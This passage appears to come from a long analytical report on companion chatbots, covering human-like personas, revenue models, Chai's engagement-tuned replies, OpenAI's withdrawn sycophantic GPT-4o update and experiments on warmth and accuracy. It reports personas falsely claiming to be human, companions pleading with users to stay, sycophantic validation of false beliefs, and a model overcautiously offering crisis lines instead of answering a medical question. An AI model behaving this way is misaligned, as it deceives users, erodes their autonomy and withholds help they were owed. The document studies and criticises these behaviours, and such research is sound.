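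Training a model to deny consciousness also makes its answers less informative. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, tested 115 models from more than 25 providers. Models that began by denying that they had any preferences went on to deny inner experience in 52% to 63% of cases, compared with 10% to 16% for models that engaged with the first question. When models trained to deny consciousness could choose their own writing prompts, they still drifted towards themes related to it. DeTure concludes that the training suppresses certain words but leaves the concepts in place. These results suggest that a denial is better evidence of how the developer trained the model than of what the model is. They don't show that a model is conscious, since human writing is full of the same themes.

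Other critics have questioned the motive. *Microsoft AI CEO's "Seemingly Conscious AI Risk"*, a response to a paper that Suleyman co-wrote, complains that the paper disclosed its writers' jobs at Microsoft without calling them a conflict of interest. Protections for AI systems could cost such companies a great deal. The complaint is fair, but a company can also profit from hinting that its product might be someone. A commentary in Fortune (2025) objects that false assurances about what machines can be only distract from people's overreliance on technology.

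But Suleyman's worry about attribution doesn't depend on his certainty. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that protected status for AI systems could make it legally and ethically difficult to step in when a chatbot is harming its user.

Freire and colleagues object that Schwitzgebel and Sebo's proposal depends on knowing a system's moral status, which nobody can currently assess. Expert opinion is not an easy substitute for such an assessment. *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* (Sandle, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the philosopher Thomas Nagel was dismissing the idea of conscious chatbots while Anthropic was introducing safeguards against abuse of its models.

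A chatbot that says it is unsure whether it is conscious does not reliably make users unsure. When Richard Dawkins asked Claude what it was like to be Claude, it replied that it didn't know whether it was like anything. Dawkins answered, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are," according to Sorbonne Université's *Two replies to Dawkins on AI consciousness*. Schwitzgebel and Sebo see a similar problem with labels. They describe a machine with an expressive face and a sign reading "I am not sentient", and expect that a user might believe the sign and still feel that someone is there.

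Uncertainty about whether language models have experiences does not excuse a company that sells declarations of love. Even if a model does have some kind of experience, there is no reason to expect it to match any one script, since the same model can play many personas. The philosopher Robert Long, in an interview summarised by Rodriguez, considers what models report about themselves noisy and easy to manipulate, though still a starting point for research. A scripted denial of experience may overstate what anyone knows, but there is no evidence behind a scripted "I love you", because a line written into a persona isn't even a report by the model about itself.

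### Intent, foresight and profit

Philosophers often define deception as intentionally causing a false belief. By that definition, many chatbot makers could deny deceiving users, since much of what makes their products seem human comes from training that nobody intended to have that effect. Ferrario and colleagues report that the philosopher Marchegiani, for this reason, doubts that anthropomorphism always counts as deception. Marchegiani thinks the real problem is the false beliefs and their effect on users' autonomy.

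Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, focus on the person deceived. They argue that deception can happen without anyone intending it, and that in social robotics it is wrong when it harms individuals or society. Their account of deception covers many more cases than one that requires intent, perhaps too many. If one user in a million came to believe that a pocket calculator was fond of them, it would be odd to say that the manufacturer had deceived anyone.

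A more sensible test of deception is what the maker knows and what it does next. A shopkeeper may not intend customers to misread a price tag, but if she notices that they keep doing so and leaves the tag up because it pays, "I didn't mean it" is a poor excuse. Danaher describes a similar account by Isaac and Bridewell, who treat "bullshitting", or reckless disregard for the truth, as a form of deception when it serves an ulterior purpose. A company that rewards whatever keeps people chatting can deceive in this sense without wanting any particular user to believe anything, if it doesn't care whether what they are told is true.

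Developers disagree about how much of the illusion is accidental. Suleyman says that seemingly conscious AI will appear only if somebody engineers it. Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, thinks an illusion of personhood can also arise unintentionally from features added to make a system useful. Rossi is probably right about memory and fluent conversation, which people want for ordinary reasons. But the illusion is no longer accidental once the maker knows about it and could fix it, and Replika's makers were hearing almost daily from users who believed it. Public Citizen adds that companies already spend money training their models not to produce abusive text, and could also train them not to invent emotions.

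Some developers have had their chatbots disclaim friendship with users and then changed course. ChatGPT once told Selinger that an AI language model couldn't form friendships. Two years later, one of its preset voices answered the same question with "Of course we are!" OpenAI may have had good reasons for a warmer style, but it must have known that ChatGPT could still give the earlier answer.

### Four cases

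Making money from invented emotion isn't wrong in itself. Charlotte Brontë hoped to sell *Jane Eyre*, whose narrator declares feelings that nobody had. This is clearly acceptable because readers know what a novel is, and the story contains no instructions about what to do after they close it.

An unlabelled sales bot misleads customers even if it never claims to care about them. Suppose a chat window on a furniture site shows "Emma" typing for a few seconds before recommending the more expensive sofa. The customer assumes that an employee is typing, because until recently that was a safe assumption. The name and the typing pause would mislead the customer even if every sentence in the chat were true. If the company left out a label because people trust Emma more without one, it is deceiving them even on the strict definition. If the company never thought about labelling the bot, it has been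 careless, and a label would fix most of the problem.

Personas that claim to be human are harder to judge, because some of them are obviously characters. In November 2026 the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked chatbots on five services whether they were human, for the Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British think tank. Phillips quotes their answers in *The Ticker Tape*. An Oscar Wilde on Character.AI said it was "quite human, I assure you", and a time traveller on Kindroid said it had been "born human". A persona on Nastia said it was "fully flesh and blood" and asked whether Phillips had been talking to "some sketchy characters". One on Nomi said it "definitely" thought that it was human.

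Few people will believe that a persona named Oscar Wilde is really Wilde. The persona on Nastia offers no such clue, and it responds to the user's doubt as if it were a joke. Even someone who has been playing along may ask "are you human?" in order to stop. Schwitzgebel and Sebo observe that people who act out intense scenes together rely on devices such as safe words to keep pretence and reality apart. A persona that stays in character when the user sincerely asks deprives the user of such a device. Bue asked repeatedly and got the same kind of answer.

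Some users ask whether a character is human as part of the story and would find a disclaimer irritating. A service could give the true answer outside the character's lines, or let adults turn off the disclaimer beforehand. Phillips's few exchanges can't show how common false answers are, but they show that companies can choose whether their chatbots answer truthfully. Pi, a chatbot that Suleyman helped create, gave a friendly reply saying that it was an AI. A second persona on Nastia admitted to being "not quite human" but added that it felt "very much alive", so a user who no longer thought it was human might still wrongly believe it was alive.

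The companion chatbot that is labelled as software but greets its user with "I missed you" is the hardest of the four cases. For a user who enjoys the fiction, the line is no worse than one spoken by a character in a novel. But a user who takes it literally has been told something false, and the company could have predicted the mistake and may earn money from it. The company often can't tell from the conversation which kind of user it has.

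Schwitzgebel and Sebo would probably let adults buy such a product if it were clearly labelled, though they would still criticise the company that sells it. They suggest that the state should perhaps ban sales to children. That seems about right for the fiction itself, but it doesn't excuse using the line on people who have shown they believe it, for instance by apologising for having left the chatbot alone. The company could also get much of the same warmth honestly. Luria argues that a companion can offer support without claiming "I also feel that way sometimes". Similarly, a chatbot can welcome someone back by asking "How did the interview go on Tuesday?" without claiming anybody was waiting.

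## Why companies gain when users believe

The maker of a companion chatbot may prefer that it greet returning users with "I missed you" rather than something honest, if that line brings more of them back. The company writes the persona as a friend, and people expect a friend to want what is good for them. But the company also sets the persona's aims, pays for the computing behind every reply and has to earn money from the relationship. This is a conflict of interest, because users rely on the company to act for them when it has a reason to do otherwise.

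A company can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong. Dentists earn money from the crowns they recommend, and most patients who are told they need a crown probably do. A chatbot's users and its maker often want the same thing, since people go back to products that help them. Their interests differ when the user would be better off going to sleep, phoning a friend, buying a cheaper sofa or cancelling the subscription. How often that happens depends partly on how the company makes its money.

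### What each way of charging rewards

| Source of revenue | What brings in more money | Does it reward time spent or retention? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Another month before the user cancels | Retention. Extra time costs the company money, because every reply uses computing power |
| Paid extras | Each purchase of more messages, a stronger model or a special feature | Time, if users pay once they reach a limit. Otherwise it rewards how much they want the extra |
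| Advertising | Views, clicks or sales, depending on the contract | Time, if advertisers pay per view. Much less if they pay per click or sale |
| Commission on purchases | Each sale the system arranges | Neither directly. It rewards spending, and users' willingness to accept a recommendation |
| Conversations as training data | More conversations, and franker ones | Time, though the money arrives only if the data improves a product |

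With a flat subscription, the most profitable customer pays every month and hardly writes. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that carry out tasks for users, show how expensive heavy use can be. The company at first offered them only on its $100-a-month plan, and an executive called them "compute-heavy". According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI added them to the $20 plan in December 2026, after making its models more efficient.

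A subscription business depends heavily on churn, the share of subscribers who cancel each month. Suppose a company earns a margin of *m* dollars a month on each subscriber and a fraction *c* of them leaves every month. A new subscriber brings in *m* in the first month, *m*(1 − *c*) on average in the second, *m*(1 − *c*)² in the third, and so on, for a total of *m*/*c*. With a margin of $10 and churn of 10%, a new subscriber is worth $100. If the company keeps two more subscribers in every hundred each month, churn falls to 8% and a new subscriber's value rises by a quarter, to $125.

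This simple version assumes that churn and margin stay constant and that a dollar next year is worth as much as a dollar now. The assumption about margin matters for chatbots. If the subscribers who stay become so attached that their extra messages cut the margin from $10 to $8, their value falls back to $100 and the company gains nothing.

A company earns the same amount whether users stay because the product improved or because leaving began to feel like abandoning someone. Leaving may feel that way when an AI companion responds to a goodbye by pleading with the user to stay. This gives companies a financial reason to encourage attachment, but it doesn't show that any particular company has done so.

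Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, cites research that fewer than 5% of companion app users subscribe, and concludes that the business model itself creates pressure to carry advertising. Several firms already sell advertising space inside chatbot conversations.

Conversations can also give companies valuable data about their users. Olof-Ors and Smit (2025), in *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, argue that people who see a chatbot as a social partner give its owner more and better data, which the owner can use to predict and influence what those people buy. They add that friendly feelings towards a product may weaken the public's appetite for regulating it. Their argument is theoretical, and they ran no experiment to test it. They also claim that companies intend these effects, but their argument shows only that companies would benefit from them.

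### Chai's experiment

A company can end up with a clingy persona without anyone wanting one. Developers routinely run A/B tests, giving different versions of a product to random groups of users and comparing the results. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a companion every month and keeps the one that more people return to. If neediness brings people back, the companion will become needier, even if the staff only look at the return figures.

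Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters written as friends, mentors or fictional figures, openly optimised for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make the company's chatbot more engaging so that more users would come back. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that is very weak by today's standards. The team had fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because training on ordinary conversations made it bland.

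Paying people to rate replies would have been slow and expensive, so the team used data on its users' behaviour. It collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and recorded what the user did next. In one version of the labels, the team counted a reply as good if the user kept writing. In another, it counted a reply as good if the user didn't press the button that generates a different reply. The team then trained a second, smaller model, called a reward model, to predict these labels. It didn't change the chatbot itself. In the live app, the chatbot generated four possible replies to each message, and the user saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

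The main test followed separate groups of new users for thirty days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model. When the reward model favoured replies that kept the conversation going, conversations were 23.6% longer and 12.1% more users were still active on day 30. When it favoured replies that users didn't ask to replace, conversations were only 3.6% longer, but retention rose by 24.7%. Combining the two goals lengthened conversations by 16.8% and raised retention by 30.3%. The margin of error on each retention figure was about 4.5 percentage points. The increases are all relative, so a 30% rise in retention could mean that 13 users in a hundred stayed instead of 10.

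The abstract links conversations up to 70% longer to the 30% rise in retention, but the version that achieved that retention lengthened conversations by only 17%. A company trying to maximize time spent would therefore have chosen a different system from one trying to maximize return visits. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo, also found that users who had very long sessions returned less often. This was only a correlation, but it gives developers some reason not to maximize conversation length.

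Chai's experiment is good evidence that a company can raise engagement by selecting replies based on users' behaviour, even with a weak model. The team didn't measure whether the users who stayed were happier, lonelier or poorer, so the experiment is poor evidence about harm. They also didn't measure how human the chatbot seemed, and users might have kept writing because a reply was tender, funny or infuriating. At least one way of seeming human, pausing as if to type, may have reduced engagement. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by about 3%, and two seconds by about 6%.

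Star ratings were much less useful than behaviour. About 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars, and a reward model trained with four stars as the target lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Explicit approval can still change a model a great deal when developers train on it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

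OpenAI trains its models to give replies that score well on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which looked sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Other changes, including to memory, had also looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

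Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". On the Sunday night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on the Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

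In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target because first impressions can mislead developers about how people will fare after weeks of use. But it still measures what users like, and a user can be satisfied for years with a chatbot that always takes their side against their family.

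The episode shows that users' approval can make a model sycophantic, and that OpenAI trusted this approval over its testers' doubts. It doesn't show that OpenAI wanted flattery to increase use. The company looked at usage patterns as well as ratings in its A/B tests, but its account doesn't describe what the usage data showed. It withdrew the update within days and promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release. All of this comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in describing the failure as a technical mistake.

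### Advertising next to the conversation

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for US adults on the free version and on Go, an $8-a-month plan. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised that ads would be labelled and separate, that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

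ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly, reaching $1 billion in annualised revenue by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which was available in 89 countries.

OpenAI chooses which ads to show based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have interacted with, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Users can turn this personalisation off, and those on the free version can avoid ads if they accept fewer messages a day. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) describes a language model that infers what the user intends over several messages and runs auctions for ad space. Advertisers never see the chat, but the more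 a user confides, the more closely OpenAI can match ads to what they want.

In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or results, so OpenAI earns more when people are about to buy something than when they talk for a long time. Two minutes spent choosing a mattress may be worth more to the company than an hour spent discussing a break-up. Under its *Ad policies*, as updated in November 2026, OpenAI also does not place ads where a user shows loneliness, grief or an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, which would exclude many conversations about break-ups. Advertising of this sort therefore gives OpenAI little reason to prolong conversations with lonely users, but it does give the company a reason to get people into the habit of bringing their decisions to ChatGPT.

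The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model's answers if its developer tuned it to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI says it doesn't do this, and the question raises a possibility without giving evidence that it has happened. But users have little way of checking. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, which shows that people kept trusting ChatGPT but not whether their trust was justified.

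Ads may also become harder to tell apart from answers. OpenAI plans to let users ask questions within an advertiser's listing before they buy. Its policies forbid ads that imitate ChatGPT's voice closely enough to mislead people, but an ad that answers questions about hiking boots will still resemble the assistant's answer above it more than a banner ad would.

### Agents that can spend the user's money

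An agent that shops for its user brings the conflict closer to the purchase. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. Within about six weeks, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up and a quarter of them used it daily, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Users pay only for more use or more advanced models, and Meta plans to earn most of its Muse revenue by charging businesses a fee when the agent helps complete a sale. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse eventually to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, which bring in several hundred dollars a year from each American.

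Suppose two shops sell the same coat. One charges $200 and pays Meta a 3% fee (a figure invented for this example), and the other charges $190 and pays Meta nothing. Meta earns $6 if its agent, Muse, picks the first shop and nothing if it picks the second, but the first choice costs the user $10 more. The user may never learn that the cheaper coat existed, because the agent is meant to save them from looking.

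Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, compares Muse to a butler and objects that "the butler's loyalty can't be in two places". Azhar prefers to book flights directly with the airline and wonders what it means for a user with that preference if Expedia is paying Meta. So far the concern is an inference from who pays whom, since neither Azhar nor Osmonbekov reports a case in which Muse steered someone to a worse deal to earn a fee.

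Online shoppers who don't use Muse are also steered toward sellers that pay. Amazon, which has blocked Muse from its site, made $68 billion from advertising in a year, mostly by selling sponsored places in its listings. An agent that skips those sponsored places could save people money even if its maker takes a commission. Whether Muse does will depend on how Meta ranks sellers that pay it against those that don't.

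OpenAI's Dots can also browse, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects, but they require a paid plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot finding that a television the user bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, and starting a refund request once the user approves. A company that earns its money from subscriptions has more reason to offer this than one that earns commissions, at least if refunds cancel the commissions, because a user who gets $300 back will probably keep paying $20 a month.

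Both companies have given their agents cute faces. Muse has a fluffy, rosy-cheeked mascot called Jolly, and OpenAI draws its dots as fuzzy coloured characters. *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* (Sataua, 2026) describes the mascots as a bet that friendliness will close a "trust gap" as companies ask people for their inboxes and credit cards. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in *Tech Companies Roll Out Cuddly Mascots to Ease AI Anxiety* (Lee, 2026), describes the aim as making AI assistants more approachable, distinct and trustworthy. These are journalists' descriptions of the companies' motives, but they are plausible. A friendly mascot could lead users to trust Muse without knowing which shops are paying Meta.

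### What pushes the other way

Companies also have commercial reasons not to exploit users' attachment. Businesses are valuable customers, and a firm that buys a chatbot to draft contracts doesn't want its staff to spend extra time chatting with it. When OpenAI introduced its advertising, it described its enterprise and subscription businesses as already strong. It has begun measuring its agents on everyday tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from mailing lists, and it advertises that newer models do this work at lower cost. A company trying to use less computing power per task has little reason to prolong conversations.

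Reputation matters too. OpenAI quickly withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o, and its advertising rules repeatedly mention keeping users' trust and protecting advertisers' brands. The rules also bar adult companion apps from advertising in ChatGPT. Rijo reports that Deepsee.io, a firm that checks the quality of advertising space, treats companion apps as a high risk for brands, partly because their age ratings are unreliable. A companion app that pushes intimacy further may find it harder to sell ads.

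Making a chatbot seem human can also lead to lawsuits. Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character.AI's maker in May 2026 over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist. A chatbot that never claims to have a profession can't expose its maker to that kind of lawsuit.

Users' attachment does not guarantee a profit. Rijo cites mid-2025 data on 337 revenue-earning companion apps, which together took in $82 million in the first half of that year. The top 10% of apps collected 89% of the category's revenue. If that share held for the half-year, the other three hundred or so averaged about $30,000 each, before computing costs. Even a very popular app may earn nothing from many of its users. Character.AI had more than twenty million monthly users in May 2026, but its basic version is free. The market is growing, though. Romantic and adult apps alone took in $162.8 million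 in the first half of 2026.

These pressures protect some users much better than others. Business customers can influence the design of a general assistant, but businesses don't buy romantic companions. Advertisers may refuse to appear beside a lonely person's conversation, but that doesn't make it less profitable to sell that person a subscription. Concern for reputation restrains a company only when people notice the problem. Over two days, the GPT-4o update changed a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and its flattery was obvious. If a small app's companion became slightly more possessive with each update, users who disliked the change might leave, and those who remained might give it excellent ratings.

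## Trust that does not match the system

High ratings show that users like a chatbot, but not that they are right to believe what it tells them. Trust is the willingness to depend on a system because one expects it to do well. Trustworthiness is whether the system would in fact do well, and reliance is acting on its output, whatever one thinks of it. People who doubt a chatbot may still follow its advice about a fever because nobody else is awake to help. They may also say in a survey that they trust a chatbot completely, yet check every figure it gives them.

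Trust calibration is the match between how far a user trusts a system and how far it deserves trust on the task at hand. The same chatbot may deserve a lot of trust on grammar and very little on local tax deadlines. Over-trust means trusting the system more than it deserves on that task, and under-trust means trusting it less. Researchers find it easier to measure the corresponding behaviour. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) uses "overreliance" for accepting wrong answers and "underreliance" for rejecting right ones. But one accepted error doesn't prove over-trust. Someone who believes a system that is right 99 times in 100 will occasionally believe something false, and may still be perfectly calibrated.

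Human-like design can cause users' trust in a system to stop matching its reliability in two ways. It can increase their trust without making the system more reliable, or it can make the system less reliable without reducing their trust. The evidence for the first effect, which critics usually have in mind, is weaker than they tend to assume.

### Whether human-like cues raise trust

The largest test is the second study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, an experiment that followed their ten-country survey. They randomly assigned 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, to one of four versions of a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Two versions had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, used slang and emojis, and varied the speed and length of their replies. The other two had a robot emoji and an even, neutral delivery. Within each pair, one version wrote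 warm and empathetic messages, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the other kept to facts and the task. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

The version with both sets of features scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness than the plainest version on a five-point scale. Either set alone added about 0.2 points. People also sent more messages to the most human-like version, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25).

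To measure trust, the researchers used a game with real money. Each participant received 100 points and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot chose how much to return. A participant who sent everything could finish with 300 points or with none. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (d = 0.002). A further test for the absence of an effect ruled out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small. People across the six countries also did not report significantly more trust when asked.

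The researchers suggest that trust didn't change because users didn't think the friendlier chatbot was more capable. Their ratings of its competence and intelligence hardly changed. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) also found, across more than 2,000 interactions, that perceived competence predicted trust but not how human a system seemed. But warmth predicted both, so a persona might still win some trust by being likeable.

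The trust game is also an odd test of over-trust, because it measures whether people expect generosity from an opponent, whereas the worry about chatbots is mostly that people will believe their answers. Participants read that the chatbot's way of deciding was unknown and that it aimed to maximise its own points, so someone who would follow its advice about a rash might still sensibly keep the money.

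Results differed between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the more human-like versions. Japanese participants reported less trust in the version that had the name, slang and emojis but no added warmth. People in Japan may be more used to human-like machines and quicker to notice a clumsy imitation, but the experiment didn't test this. Only about 100 people per country used each version. The team also made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, and chance alone would make about five of them look significant. The researchers call the country results exploratory.

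### Studies that find more trust

Many other studies do link human-like design to trust, but they often measure something different. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people asked a chatbot for investment advice. The chatbot was named "David" or "bot#156", had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, and wrote in a friendly or a procedural style. The friendly style made it seem more human, the photo of a person made it seem slightly more so, and the name made no difference.

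People who saw the adviser as more human also trusted it more. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation was 0.39 for cognitive trust, which is confidence in an adviser's competence, and 0.59 for affective trust, which is a feeling that the adviser means well. But the features that the researchers assigned at random made no significant difference to either kind of trust.

Only the random assignment can show that a cue had an effect. When the same person rates a chatbot's humanity and its trustworthiness a minute apart, the two ratings may agree because that person was enjoying the conversation. Reani and colleagues think the cues affect trust indirectly, by changing how human the adviser seems. They may be right, but the friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by only 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, so any resulting effect on trust could easily have been too small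 to detect.

A similar caution applies to an experiment by Cohn and colleagues on voice and wording, including whether a system calls itself "I". As Reani and colleagues summarise it, people who saw the system as more human rated its information as more accurate and the risk from misinformation as lower. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of chatbots with adjustable personalities, reports that participants trusted automation more after using the chatbot than before. That comparison can't separate the effect of the personality from that of using a chatbot that worked.

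There is good reason to worry that people trust AI too much in health, but less evidence that human-like design is the cause. Reani and colleagues cite research in which people found AI medical advice more trustworthy than doctors' advice, whether or not the AI was right. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people answering medical questions with an AI's help checked fewer facts and did worse than people without it. Neither result depends on a name or a friendly tone, so a fluent, confident answer may be enough to cause over-trust.

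Yazan and colleagues came closer to measuring over-trust itself, because they chose which of the chatbot's answers would be wrong. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror, along with the chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were wrong. Some people saw a neutral chatbot, and others saw a warm one that gave the same answers but used emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic further. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

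Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with the chatbot's wrong answers. If warmth had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Yet people with the warm chatbot did not get significantly more questions wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so some people who agreed with the chatbot might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer.

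Warmth also seems to have increased agreement with right answers by almost as much, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, the warm chatbot made people more willing to agree in general, but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Greater willingness to agree does more harm when a chatbot is wrong more often, and this one was designed to be wrong half the time. If a chatbot is nearly always right, a little more agreement could help.

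The experiment also found that participants often trusted the chatbot too little. Those who thought a question was too hard for it tended to reject its answer, which helped them when the answer was wrong but hurt them when it was right. Checking was mostly a matter of habit, with 82 people opening outside websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Warmth had no significant effect on checking, but people who already trusted chatbots were much less likely to check.

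These studies disagree largely because they measured different things. People may say they feel good about a friendly adviser without sending it more money or rating it as more competent. The stakes differed too. An investor or a patient has more reason to wonder whether a chatbot is reliable than someone chatting briefly about food does, although Reani and colleagues' participants were only acting out an investment decision. The experiments also lasted only minutes, so they reveal little about how far someone will trust a companion that has remembered details of their life for a year.

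*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi et al., 2025) reports a laboratory study with 64 participants. They were more satisfied with an extroverted AI adviser and felt more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice. The sample is too small for a firm estimate, but the result suggests that changing an adviser's persona can change the quality of its advice as well as how users feel about it.

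### Making a model warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this directly by making five existing models warmer. They used GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies with more warmth, empathy, informality and validation, while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the new versions sounded warmer.

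Next, the team put the same questions to each original model and its warm version. The questions covered general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, and all had a clear right answer. Some prompts included a sentence about the user's mood, relationship with the chatbot or reasons for asking. Others included a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The team analysed almost 440,000 answers. GPT-4o marked them as right or wrong, and people checked a sample of its marks.

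| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the plain questions wrong, depending on the task, so 7.4 more errors per hundred answers is a large increase. The increase was largest in medicine, at 8.6 points, and smallest in general knowledge, at 4.9. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. The gap between the warm and original models was wider when a user was sad or already believed something false than when a user simply asked a question, but anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot did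 not significantly change it.

The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example. When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945, an original model answered that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version's answer called the question an "intriguing piece of history" and added, "Many believe that Adolf Hitler did indeed escape from Berlin". It included the caveat that there was no definitive proof, but cited declassified American documents in support of the claim. A reader could conclude that historians disagree.

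Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever tone it teaches, so the team also needed to show that warmth was responsible for the errors. They retrained Qwen-32b, GPT-4o and the larger Llama on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models' replies were also shorter on average, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after the team controlled for length. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, sometimes had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

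People who want to be kind often soften a hard truth or avoid contradicting a friend, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models learned to do the same from human writing. Another possibility is that people who rate chatbot replies reward warmth over correctness when the two conflict. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

It also leaves open how large the effect is in products people use now. All five models date from 2024, and companies train their chatbots in more elaborate ways and can reward accuracy alongside warmth. The worst results would be rare if people seldom say they are sad when asking a factual question. But the effect could be larger in a romantic companion, because the study used ordinary conversations for training and a company building such a product might use far more emotional material.

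### Whether warmth is to blame

Six months later, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) challenged the finding in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argued that the earlier study lacked a comparison with a model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They rebuilt the training data as a larger set of 15,870 conversations and fine-tuned three small models on either the original replies or warmer versions.

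Training on the original replies harmed the models about as much as training on the warm ones. On a test of common falsehoods, for example, Llama's score fell from 74% to 65% with either set of replies. Qwen's fell from 82% to 73% with the original replies and to 76% with the warm ones. The team attributes the declines to "distribution shift", meaning the models were trained on long, chatty conversations and then tested on single factual questions.

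The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Shi and colleagues used models with around eight billion parameters and roughly ten times as many conversations, while Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison only on their three largest models. Small models seem easier to damage. In the earlier experiment, the eight-billion-parameter Llama was the only model whose score fell on a broad test of knowledge. Much of the loss in small models may therefore come from retraining of any kind. For larger models, the cold comparison is still good evidence that warmth reduces accuracy, though cold replies are also more concise and direct, which might improve accuracy.

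Shi and colleagues' own results also give some support to the idea that constant warmth has drawbacks. In a second experiment, they trained models on a smaller set of examples that matched the tests more closely. One version used a warm tone throughout. The other was direct for mathematics, firm when a user pressed a false claim, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most of the earlier losses disappeared in both. But on a test of whether a model sticks to what it has elsewhere said is true when pressed to contradict it, the always-warm version scored lower than the original for all three models. It also scored lower than the varied version, by 15 points for Llama, 29 for Qwen and 7 for DeepSeek.

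Their work also complicates the finding about sadness. When they added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, the models scored higher on that honesty test but usually did worse at medical reasoning. The original Llama sometimes gave an emotional user details of crisis services instead of answering the medical question. This kind of error comes from excessive caution and does not require a flattering persona.

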